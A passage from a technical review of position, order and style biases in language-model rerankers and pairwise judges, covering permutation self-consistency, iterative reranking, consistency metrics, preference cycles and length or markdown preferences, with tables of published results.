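| Reweighted loss without rotated groups | 0.525 | 0.519 |
| Both (DebiasFirst) | 0.524 | 0.520 |

A reranker trained without shuffling scored about ten points lower on shuffled input. Random shuffling, which RankZephyr's training already included, removed most of that drop. Rotation or reweighting removed most of what remained, and combining the two helped almost no more than using either alone. These results are strong evidence that unbalanced training data causes much of the bias in trained rerankers.

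All these tests used windows of 20 passages, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well with 100 in one prompt. The average score can also stay the same while the top passages for individual questions change.

### Permutation self-consistency

Training isn't an option for most users of commercial models. They can instead show the same list in several orders and combine the results. *Found in the Middle* introduced a version of this called permutation self-consistency in 2023:

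1. Shuffle the passages at random, without changing the instructions.
2. Have the model rank them.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, 20 times in the main experiments.
4. Return the central ranking, the one that disagrees with the results on the fewest pairs. This is Kemeny's method.

Suppose three shuffles of the Ashford pool produce these rankings:

- A, E, D, B, C
- A, D, E, C, B
- E, A, D, B, C

The central ranking is A, E, D, B, C. It differs from the second ranking on two pairs and from the third on one, for a total of three differences in 30 pair verdicts.

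The central ranking approaches the correct one as the number of shuffles grows, provided that a random part of the order is right in each result and the rest is random. A constant bias, such as a preference for long passages, breaks this assumption.

The method worked well on tasks with a definite right order. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions, the τ between its order and the correct one rose from 0.835 to 0.896. Across all the tasks, five shuffles gave about 67% of the gain from 20 shuffles. Raising the temperature (the setting that makes the model's replies more varied) had little effect on the results, so randomness in the replies could not replace shuffling.

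The passage results are more mixed. *Found in the Middle* also started from the reversed search order, which makes it possible to see how much of the order effect the shuffles removed. These are nDCG@10 scores for the TREC 2019 questions, after a BM25 search:

| Model and list | Search order, one run | Reversed, one run | Search order, 20 shuffles | Reversed, 20 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 20 passages | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
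| GPT-4, 20 passages | 0.609 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.656 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 in windows | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.708 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4, 100 in windows | 0.750 | 0.678 | 0.757 | 0.696 |

With 20 passages in one prompt, shuffling left only a small gap between the two starting orders. With 100 passages, the gap was still about 13 points for GPT-3.5 and six for GPT-4. The program shuffled passages only within each window, so the starting order still determined which passages the model compared with each other and how many windows each passage had to pass through. Permutation self-consistency therefore works best on a shortlist that fits into one prompt.

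GPT-4 did better when the 20 passages were in reverse search order than when they were in search order, so early places aren't always an advantage. GPT-3.5 was more likely to reverse pairs near the middle of the list, while GPT-4 was more likely to reverse pairs near the end, so a correction measured on one model may not suit another.

Combining rankings from several shuffles helps less when the model was trained on shuffled lists. RankVicuna, which was trained this way, improved slightly when BM25 did the first search but got slightly worse with SPLADE, a stronger search method. Qiao and colleagues found that a single run of DebiasFirst did better than 20 combined runs of FIRST in all 20 trials on the TREC 2019 questions and in 17 of 20 on the 2020 questions. Combining shuffles also improved DebiasFirst, but by less than it improved FIRST.

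### Feeding the output back in

Another way to use extra calls is iterative reranking, in which the output of one pass becomes the input order for the next. Czinczoll, Liu and Betello, in *Iterative Reranking as a Compute-Scaling Method for LLM-based Rankers*, tested this with three models on passages and on products from Amazon's search. Each pass was a full run of the sliding window. The first four columns are for TREC 2019 passages and the last two for products:

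| Model | nDCG@5, pass 1 | Pass 5 | nDCG@40, pass 1 | Pass 5 | Products, nDCG@5, pass 1 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.534 | 0.562 | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.521 | 0.564 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.496 | 0.523 | 0.766 | 0.738 |

The top 40 improved for all three models, but the top five improved only for Qwen. This is probably because one pass of the sliding window leaves the passages below the top ten only partly sorted, so later passes have more to correct there. The second pass produced well over half of the gain in nDCG@40. A system that sends only a few passages to the answering model would benefit little from that gain.

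Every model improved at both depths on a second passage benchmark of 147 questions about events after April 2025, but Qwen and Gemma got worse on products.

Iterative reranking doesn't remove position bias, and can reinforce it when each pass starts from the previous pass's output. If the model favours passages near the start of the list and wrongly ranks passage D above passage E, D starts the next pass with an advantage. Shuffling the list between passes stops one pass's ranking from determining the next pass's input order.

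### Accuracy, even exposure and consistency

The methods so far mostly aim for better rankings. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, presented at the RecSys conference in 2026, examines whether better or less biased rankings are also more stable. It uses small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) to rank films and books for users, rather than passages for questions.

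Each prompt contained some of a user's past choices and a list of 15, 25 or 50 candidates. The researchers showed the model each list in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from the model's probabilities for the candidates' labels, so a given prompt always produced the same ranking and any change came from the order.

They measured consistency in three ways:

- **Pairwise instability** divides the list into regions, such as the start, middle and end. For two items, it finds how often one beats the other in each combination of regions, then takes the highest share minus the lowest. If A beats D in every shuffle with A near the start and D near the end, but in only 40% of shuffles with the places reversed, the instability is at least 0.6.
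- **Global inconsistency** looks for the single ranking that best fits all 20 results, using Kemeny's criterion, and gives the share of pair verdicts that contradict it. If that ranking puts A above D and 18 of the 20 results agree, the pair contributes 0.1.
- **Output agreement** is the average τ between the 20 rankings.

Pairwise instability is better for comparing methods than as an error rate. Three regions make nine combinations, so 20 shuffles provide only about two observations of each. With so few observations, chance alone can produce a large gap between the highest and lowest shares.

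The researchers compared the uncorrected model with three remedies. Bootstrapping combines three shuffled rankings with a Borda count. Repeated selection takes the model's top item, removes it, shuffles the rest and prompts the model again. STELLA first measures how the model's choices depend on position. It then collects several rankings and uses each winner's position in the input to update its estimate of which item is best.

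These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists in which the top five included a film the user later chose.

| Method | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |
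| Repeated selection | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |

STELLA had the best hit rate and by far the worst consistency for all three models, on both films and books. Its output agreement was always below 0.13, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for the uncorrected models and 0.76 to 0.83 for repeated selection. At least 43% of pairs changed order between two shuffles with STELLA, compared with 8% to 12% with repeated selection.

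With STELLA, the top five also drew more evenly from across the input list, though the rankings remained unstable. Without it, the Llama model put items from late in the list in the top five too often, the opposite of the bias in Qiao and colleagues' placement test.

A test of a judge model has to measure accuracy, exposure and consistency separately. For example, a judge that returned a random order every time would have even exposure and an average τ of zero. One that always sorted passages alphabetically would also have even exposure, and its τ would be 1, but neither judge would be useful for finding evidence.

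The results from these models may exaggerate the conflict between accuracy and consistency. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) used the same two collections and measured agreement between the top fives from different shuffles. For STELLA, agreement was 0.21 to 0.25. If this is the share of items in common, STELLA's top fives were nearly random, since two random choices of five from 25 would score 0.20 on average. In that case, STELLA probably had the best hit rate only because the uncorrected models were also poor at predicting what people would choose. The Llama model's hit rate on films rose from 0.480 to 0.988 with training, which supports this explanation.

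The advantage of repeated selection also appears with a larger model. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested an earlier version with Llama 3.3 70B. They measured τ between the rankings of a film list and of the same list reversed:

| Items in the list | Rank all at once | Repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
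| 30 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Ordinary ranking became less stable as the list grew, but repeated selection stayed almost as stable. Choosing several items per call reduced the number of calls but also some of the gain in stability. With 20 films, τ fell from 0.72 when the model chose one film per call to 0.61 when it chose five. Repeated selection was more accurate than ordinary ranking on films but less accurate on books, so its stability didn't guarantee better choices here either.

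### When equally good rerankers keep different passages

In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and consistency for passages. They work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal search. They tested 18 collections of passages, with ten shuffles per question. The models read 20 passages in a prompt and score each one. A program then keeps every passage that scores above a threshold, using the same threshold for every shuffle.

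They measured how much the kept sets overlap, dividing the number of passages in both sets by the number in either. If one order keeps A and E and another keeps A and D, the overlap is 1/3. In a separate test on three collections of questions that need several passages, a fixed answering model read the top five of about ten passages. The last column shows how often its answer changed between two orders:

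| Scorer | nDCG@10 | Overlap of kept sets | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.370 | 0.439 | 22.1% |
| The same, averaged over ten shuffles | 0.465 | 0.707 | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.468 | 0.707 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one order | 0.449 | 0.656 | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, adapted DebiasFirst training | 0.454 | 0.759 | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, consistency training | 0.459 | 0.835 | 12.5% |

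The five trained versions in the full study (three are in the table) were practically equal on nDCG@10, within 0.010 of one another, but their overlaps ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. nDCG@10 depends on the order of the top ten passages, while whether a passage passes a threshold depends on its score, so a small change in score near the threshold can remove a passage without affecting nDCG@10 much.

GPT-5.4's result depends on how the program handles ties. In nearly half of its pairs, the two passages had the same score. The 9.4% in the table comes from a tie-break that ignores input order. When the program left tied passages in their input order, 20.0% of the answers changed. Appending omitted passages in input order causes the same problem. Sorting tied passages by a fixed document number is an easy fix.

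Consistency training is Frohmann and colleagues' own method. During training, the model scores the same passages in two orders, and the loss has two parts:

loss = (score in the first order − target score)² + λ × variance of the score across the orders

The program averages both parts over the passages, and λ sets the weight on consistency. Without the first part, a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every passage the same score. The target scores came from the untrained model itself, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger teacher model.

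The simplest remedy is to score one passage per call, so order can't affect the result. A version trained to do this did just as well on ordinary passage ranking, with an nDCG@10 of 0.466. Scoring 20 passages together reduced the time per question by 45%, and on questions that need several passages, reading them together also improved nDCG@10 by 0.043. The Ashford question is one of these, so a shared prompt may be worth using there despite its order effects.

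### What the remedies cost

Changing the model itself can nearly remove order effects while still ranking all the items in a single call. Bito and colleagues' *One Pass, Any Order* describes InvariRank, which puts all the items in one prompt but blocks attention between them. It also gives every item the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the shared instructions. Agreement between rankings from different shuffles rose to a τ of 0.98–0.99. Most of this came from blocking attention, which alone reached 0.92 in a test on films, compared with 0.54 for shared position numbers alone.

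But InvariRank can no longer compare items, so it couldn't detect that D repeats A. It effectively makes pointwise judgements of many items in one call. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered nDCG@10 by two to three points on films and two to five on books.

The table gives the calls needed to rank a list of 25 that fits into one prompt:

| Remedy | Calls per list | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
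| None | 1 | None |
| Bootstrapping | 3, all at once | None |
| Permutation self-consistency | 5 to 20, all at once | None |
| Iterative reranking, five passes | 5, one after another | None |
| Repeated selection | 25, one after another | None |
| STELLA | Up to 10 | Up to 18,750 calls to measure the bias |
| DebiasFirst | 1 | 30,000 calls to measure the bias, then training |
| Consistency training | 1 | Training with two orders per example |
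| InvariRank | 1 | Training and a change to the model's attention |

(STELLA's figure assumes 150 test lists with one relevant item each, placed in all 25 positions five times.)

An ordinary pass over 100 passages in windows of 20 takes nine calls. Five shuffles per window take 45 calls, the same as five iterative passes, but the shuffles for each window can run in parallel, so they need only nine sequential rounds. Twenty shuffles per window take 180 calls.

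Repeated selection takes only a few calls if the answering model needs only a few passages, because the program can stop early. Choosing two Ashford passages takes two calls. To avoid ending up with A and D, the program should include the first choice in the second prompt and ask the model what is still missing.

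## Contradictory and unstable preferences

A judge model that sees every pair of passages in both orders can still be unreliable in three ways:

- It prefers E to D, D to C, and C to E. This is a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three verdicts.
- It gives different verdicts when someone runs the identical prompt again.
- Its verdict on a passage changes with the other passages in the prompt.

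### Counting cycles

If every pair of passages has a winner, the preferences among any three passages (a triad) are either consistent or form a cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triads is enough to find every contradiction.

A program can count the cycles from each passage's number of wins. In a consistent triad, exactly one passage beats the other two. In a cycle, none does. A passage that beats w opponents beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so for n passages

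cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w_i(w_i − 1)/2

In the Ashford table of repeated comparisons, A beats four opponents more often than not, D and E beat two each, and B and C beat one each. The five passages form 10 groups of three. A beats both others in six of these groups, and D and E each do so in one. The remaining two groups are cycles. In one, E beats D, D beats C, and C beats E. In the other, E beats B, B beats C, and C beats E. Reversing C's win over E would remove both cycles.

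The statisticians Kendall and Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940:

coefficient = 1 − cycles / largest possible number of cycles

The largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For five passages it is 5, so the Ashford coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

That is not much better than chance. Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which make a cycle, so a judge that flips a coin for every pair produces cycles in about a quarter of triads. With five passages, this judge's coefficient would average 0.5, reach 0.6 or more 47% of the time, and be a perfect 1 about 12% of the time. With 100 passages, it would average only about 0.03, so the coefficient is much more informative for a large pool.

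The coefficient also doesn't measure margins, so A's 9–1 win over B counts the same as C's 6–4 win over E. A judge that always preferred the longer passage would have a coefficient of 1.

### Cycles among passages

*LLM-RankFusion* (2024; journal version 2026) is the main study of contradictions in passage ranking. The researchers tested nine models: Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-UL2, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma-7B, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model compared every pair of the top 100 BM25 passages, in both orders, for each of 43 TREC 2019 questions.

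If a verdict flipped with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Ties make two more kinds of contradiction possible. With one tie, E ties with D, but E beats C and C beats D. With two ties, E ties with D and D ties with C, but E beats C. These are the average numbers per question for six of the models, out of 161,700 triads:

| Model | Cycles | One tie | Two ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.7 | 156 | 13,327 | 13,483 |
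| Llama-3-70B | 10 | 199 | 4,534 | 4,743 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29 | 623 | 5,557 | 6,209 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 706 | 6,850 | 7,596 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 755 | 3,695 | 4,528 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 709 | 4,721 | 5,534 |

Cycles made up less than 0.1% of triads for every model, but the count of cycles is misleading on its own. Gemma-7B had the fewest cycles but the most contradictions in total. It strongly favoured one position in the prompt, which turned many of its verdicts into ties, and a triad with a tie can't be a cycle.

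Triads with two ties aren't always a fault. If passage E is slightly better than D, and D is slightly better than C, a judge may detect only the larger difference between E and C.

The researchers conclude that larger models usually contradict themselves less. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but GPT-4 had about twice as many cycles as GPT-3.5, despite having the fewest contradictions overall.

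### How the starting order changes the ranking

Contradictions harm the ranking most when a program sorts the passages, because the program accepts each comparison without checking it. Bubble sort moves a passage up one place at a time, and only when it beats the passage above it. A good passage that starts at the bottom therefore needs a long run of wins, and a single tie or loss stops it.

To create a hard case, the *LLM-RankFusion* researchers had each model compare every pair, ranked the passages from the results, and reversed that ranking to get the starting order. These are the nDCG@10 scores for four of the models:

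| Model | Bubble sort, BM25 order | Bubble sort, hard order | Heapsort, BM25 order | Heapsort, hard order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.654 | 0.126 | 0.685 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.724 | 0.360 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.647 | 0.125 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4 | 0.720 | 0.396 | 0.735 | 0.727 |

The hard order ruined bubble sort but barely affected heapsort, which moves passages in longer jumps. Another starting order might be hard for heapsort.

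*LLM-RankFusion* combines three remedies:

1. **An example in the prompt.** The model sees a sample comparison in both orders, with the same passage winning each time.
2. **Calibration.** The program compares each passage's probability of winning from first place. Suppose A wins with a probability of 0.80 when it comes first, and D wins with 0.60 when it comes first. A is then the winner, with a calibrated preference of exp(0.80) / (exp(0.80) + exp(0.60)) ≈ 0.55. This always gives the same winner as averaging the probabilities or the log-odds, and it leaves almost no ties.
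3. **Fusion.** The program merges several rankings with a Borda count. The rankings can come from different sorts or from different models.

The next table shows average nDCG@10 over 100 runs from different starting orders. "Corrected" sorts use the example and calibration, and the last column shows the result of merging the two corrected sorts.

| Model | Bubble sort | Bubble sort, corrected | Heapsort | Heapsort, corrected | Fused |
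|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.537 | 0.702 | 0.657 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.518 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4 | 0.699 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the example and calibration, which address order effects rather than cycles. Fusing the two sorts, the remedy for cycles, added almost nothing to corrected heapsort. For these models, ties caused by order flips were probably a much bigger problem than cycles.

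Fusing rankings from different models had mixed results. With corrected pairwise comparisons and bubble sort, Flan-T5-XXL scored 0.711 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.715, and their merged ranking scored 0.731. With setwise comparisons, they scored 0.711 and 0.633, and their merged ranking scored 0.640. Fusion is a sensible precaution if nobody knows which ranker is better, but a weak ranker can make the merged ranking worse than the better ranker's own.

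All nine models are now old. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and reports that contradictory preferences are still common, vary between models and tasks, and are worse in weaker judges. Brocai and Becker cite a 2026 study that attributes 85–90% of contradictions to ties, which is consistent with the passage results.

### Contradictions and the quality of the ranking

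Brocai and Becker also counted contradictory triads in their comparisons of school texts and student essays. Cycles rounded to 0.0% of triads for all six judges on both kinds of text. Triads with two ties made up 4% to 29%, and their share correlated at 0.93 with the rate of order flips, so counting contradictions added little to what the swap test had already shown.

How often a model contradicted itself was also a poor predictor of how good its final ranking was. Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself in 27% of triads on the school texts and GPT-5.4-nano in about 11%, but their rankings matched the human one about equally well.

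Brocai and Becker's simulation supports their view that errors on close pairs do little harm. They created artificial judges that each agreed with human comparisons 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more of a judge's errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality, the worse its ranking was.

Pokharel and colleagues compared two kinds of consistency. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. Each model compared about 40% of the pairs in a dataset, and a program turned the verdicts into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process with a new sample of pairs, and calculated the coefficient of consistency for each run and Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

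Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles (the highest coefficient) on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable ranking (the highest τ) on all four. For families, Qwen had a coefficient of 0.79 and a τ of 0.93, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for Llama. On two of the other datasets, Qwen's lead in τ was negligible. A judge can contradict itself often and still produce nearly the same ranking each time, because a ranking combines many verdicts.

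The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. In a large pool, the coefficient is roughly 1 minus four times the share of triads that are cycles, so 2–5% of triads were cycles, far more than in *LLM-RankFusion*. One likely reason is that the models saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. An order effect could therefore produce a wrong verdict and a cycle instead of a tie.

Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right. Pokharel and colleagues tested accuracy only in a simulation in which verdicts followed the Bradley–Terry model. A higher coefficient meant a more accurate ranking in that simulation.

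They also argue that real models don't behave like the simulation. In the simulation, the share of triads that were cycles fell quickly as the pool grew, but in the real data it stayed about the same. This is weak evidence because they made the smaller pools by randomly sampling the full dataset, and a random sample has the same expected share of cycles as the full dataset for any judge.

Their practical advice is still useful. Before ranking a large pool, a developer can have the judge compare every pair among 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons, and calculate the coefficient. If it is low, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the contradictions. If it is high but the ranking changes from run to run, the ranking requires more comparisons.

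### Repeating the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it repeats a comparison. The test used 29 tasks in areas such as writing, coding and reasoning, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times and could reply "tie".

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair, but the rate varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while the rate was above 20% for 28% of the pairs and reached 56% for the worst pair.

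A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. It therefore makes sense to repeat every important comparison a few times, then run more only for pairs with split verdicts.

Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences on the provider's servers. However, the main experiment showed the answers in a random order each time, so some of the changes were probably caused by the order.

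The pairs were also deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10. Most pairs in a candidate pool are easier to compare, but A and D in the Ashford pool are about as close.

Rewording the prompt can affect the verdict as much as repeating it. Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Running one prompt 50 times doesn't reveal this instability.

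### Verdicts that depend on the other passages

In a setwise or listwise prompt, whether the judge selects a passage may depend on which other passages are in the prompt. If E calls the bridge "the Mill Lane crossing" and A uses both names, a judge given both passages can infer that the names refer to the same bridge. A judge given E with B and C instead may reject E.

*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* defines a passage's contextual relevance as its average chance of being selected across all the groups and orders in which it could appear. The paper describes training Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a small group of passages and then list the relevant ones.

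To find out why its verdicts varied, they took one relevant passage for each question in the BRIGHT benchmark and showed it to the model 30 times under each of three conditions. In one, the prompt was identical every time. In another, the companions stayed the same but the order changed. In the last, both the companions and the order changed. The differences between the conditions give a rough breakdown of the variance:

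| Passages in the group | Random variation | Order | Companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

The companions had a real but small effect. More than half of the variance appeared even when the prompt was identical, but the temperature was 0.6, and a lower setting would probably reduce this variance. The model was also not very good at the task, selecting the relevant passage only 26–28% of the time.

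The researchers' reranker, TS-SetRank, estimates contextual relevance by sampling. It draws random groups of ten from a pool of 100 and records how often the model selects each passage. The estimate is

contextual relevance ≈ (times selected + 1) / (times shown + 2)

A passage that the model selected in four of five groups gets a score of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. The added 1 and 2 keep a passage that has appeared only once or twice from getting an extreme score.

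After this random phase, the program can choose the groups by Thompson sampling. For each passage, it draws a random number from the range of values that are plausible given the results so far, then puts the ten passages with the highest numbers in the next prompt. This favours passages with high estimates but still gives those with uncertain estimates a chance.

The table shows nDCG@10 for the best adaptive version on each benchmark:

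| Benchmark | BM25 | Setwise heapsort | Random groups, 100 calls | Adaptive groups, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | 0.235 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| BEIR, nine datasets | 0.357 | 0.408 | 0.421 | 0.431 |

Adaptive sampling helped more when calls were limited. After 50 calls on BEIR, it scored 0.417, while random groups scored 0.393. However, adaptive sampling is slower because each group depends on the results of the previous ones, whereas random groups can all run at once.

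The advantage over heapsort comes partly from averaging over companions and partly from getting more judgements per call. Heapsort used groups of three and about 110 calls, so the sampling methods got far more judgements from a similar number of calls. The averages also hide a bad result on Touché, a set of debate questions, where both kinds of sampling scored about 0.29 and BM25 alone scored 0.44.

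Averaging also works poorly when a passage is useful only in combination with another. If the judge rates E highly only when A is in the same group, and A is in one group in eleven, E's average will be low even if A and E are the best pair. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats passages as independent and doesn't suit questions that need several passages together.

### Two explanations for a cycle

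A cycle may be due to chance. If E has a 69% chance of beating C in each comparison, as the Bradley–Terry strengths imply, C would still win at least six of ten about 5% of the time.

Noise of this kind disappears with more data. For example, *Game Arena* (2026) reports that random samples of 1,000 games between eight language models contained about two cycles on average, but the full set of results contained none.

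A cycle may also come from several criteria in conflict. Suppose a judge applies one of three criteria each time, with equal probability:

| Criterion | Order |
|---|---|
| Gives its answer directly | E, D, C |
| Explains the cause | D, C, E |
| Has a formal, official style | C, E, D |

Each criterion ranks the passages consistently, but E beats D on two of the three criteria, D beats C on two, and C beats E on two. A judge that uses each criterion a third of the time therefore prefers E to D, D to C and C to E, each two-thirds of the time. Repeating the comparisons would only make this cycle clearer. The philosopher Condorcet showed in 1785 that the same thing can happen when people vote.

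In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise alone could explain the contradictions. They had seven open models compare 50 items on each of four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models judged every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

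If a judge has one underlying order plus independent noise, and E beats D 60% of the time and D beats C 70% of the time, then E should beat C at least 70% of the time. In the Ashford table, E beats C only 40% of the time, a shortfall of 30 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over all triads and compared the result with what chance would produce under a single underlying order. The real shortfalls were significantly larger for every model and subject, even when the wording and presentation order were held fixed.

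They then fitted a model with up to five underlying rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry strengths and its own share of the choices. In most cases, this model predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, needed about four rankings for the moral dilemmas.

Questions about population have a correct answer, so not all of these orders reflect conflicting values or criteria. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orders and 41st in the most common one. The model seems to have been confused about Denver in particular. A judge could be similarly confused about a passage if it only sometimes identified "the Mill Lane crossing" as the Ashford bridge.

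The evidence against pure noise is stronger than the evidence for several orders. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit used a single order on three of the four subjects, although the earlier test had rejected one order plus noise. Chawla and colleagues didn't test passages. They also acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like extra orders, and that they have no independent confirmation of the orders they found.

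Two checks would help explain a cycle in a candidate pool. The one that takes less work is to repeat the comparisons that form the cycle. If the Bradley–Terry strengths are right, C should win about 31 of 100 more comparisons with E. If it wins about 60, luck doesn't explain the cycle.

The other check is to have the judge compare the passages on one criterion at a time. If each criterion gives a consistent order and the cycle appears only in the overall verdict, the criteria conflict. If a single criterion still produces a stable cycle, the judge is probably misreading one of the passages.

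How to handle contradictory preferences depends on their cause. If the cause is noise, averaging or fitting a Bradley–Terry model works well. If the criteria conflict, averaging still produces a ranking, but that ranking depends on weights that nobody chose. Treating the whole cycle as a tie, as Agrawal and colleagues do, can make the choice arbitrary. Their method accepts any members of a tied group when there isn't room for all of them, so a system that needs two Ashford passages could return A with B, C, D or E.

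Fixing the criteria is better for the Ashford pool. Requiring a passage to answer at least one part of the question removes C, which is in both cycles, and the remaining verdicts give a consistent order.

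## Length, style and other features that sway the model

Consistency tests can't reveal a preference for long passages, because a judge model that always chose the longer one would be perfectly consistent. Detecting this preference requires a separate test that varies the length of the passages.

### Changing one feature

The test keeps a passage's facts fixed, changes one surface feature, and counts how many verdicts change. Suppose A contains these sentences:

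> Inspectors found a crack in a north-side hanger. The council closed the bridge the same day.

A padded copy gives the same facts in three times as many words:

> The inspectors found a crack in a hanger on the north side of the bridge. The council closed the bridge the same day.

The most direct test is to have the judge compare A with its padded copy, in both orders, and allow it to reply "tie". Over many passages,

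length preference = share of verdicts for the longer text − share for the shorter text

If 100 verdicts include 55 for the padded copy, 15 for the original and 30 ties, the preference is 0.40.

This exaggerates the practical effect, because the two texts differ in nothing else. A more realistic test compares A with D, then the padded copy of A with D, and counts how often the winner changes. Any edit may change a few verdicts, so the test also needs a harmless edit as a control. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used the control of adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end of web texts. If padding changes 12 verdicts in 100 and the control changes four, padding probably caused about eight of the changes.

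The same method works for other features:

| Feature | Edited copy of A |
|---|---|
| Headings | The same sentences, with headings and bullet points |
| Tone | The same facts in a journalist's voice |
| Query words | The same facts, with more of the question's own words |
| Source | The same text under a blogger's name |
| Date | The same text with a later publication date |

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a severe version of the date test. It gives the last of 100 ranked passages the newest invented date and dates every other passage one year earlier than the passage below it, so a reranker that sorted only by recency would reverse the list.

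Someone should also read a sample of the edited copies. If a shortened copy of A no longer mentions the hanger, a lower grade is correct.

### The "Judging the Judges" study

Soumik (2026, *Judging the Judges*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) ran tests like these on five judge models, using chatbot answers rather than retrieved passages.

Each controlled pair isolated one feature. The position pairs contained two identical answers. The style pairs presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose, in both orders. In the length pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. A further 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

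| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length | Chose complete over cut answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, so style had a much larger effect in these tests. But the tests measured position bias with identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. When Soumik had GPT-4o judge ordinary pairs in both orders and counted disagreements as ties, its ties rose from 4% to 21%, so order still affected many verdicts. The 21-judge audit also found larger position biases in some models.

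The length preferences differ in direction, but the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because the net difference is six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was the shorter one. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the measure partly reflects something other than padding.

A preference for markdown might be reasonable if it helps readers. To test this, Soumik and one other person chose between the two styles for 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73–97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too large to dismiss. On factual questions, which are the closest to evidence selection, the markdown preference ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4o to 1.00 for Claude.

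The study counts nine strategies, including the uncorrected baseline. The main results cover four corrections:

- **Swap:** judge both orders and call any disagreement a tie.
- **Rubric:** score five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before choosing.
- **Reasoning:** analyse the answers step by step before choosing.
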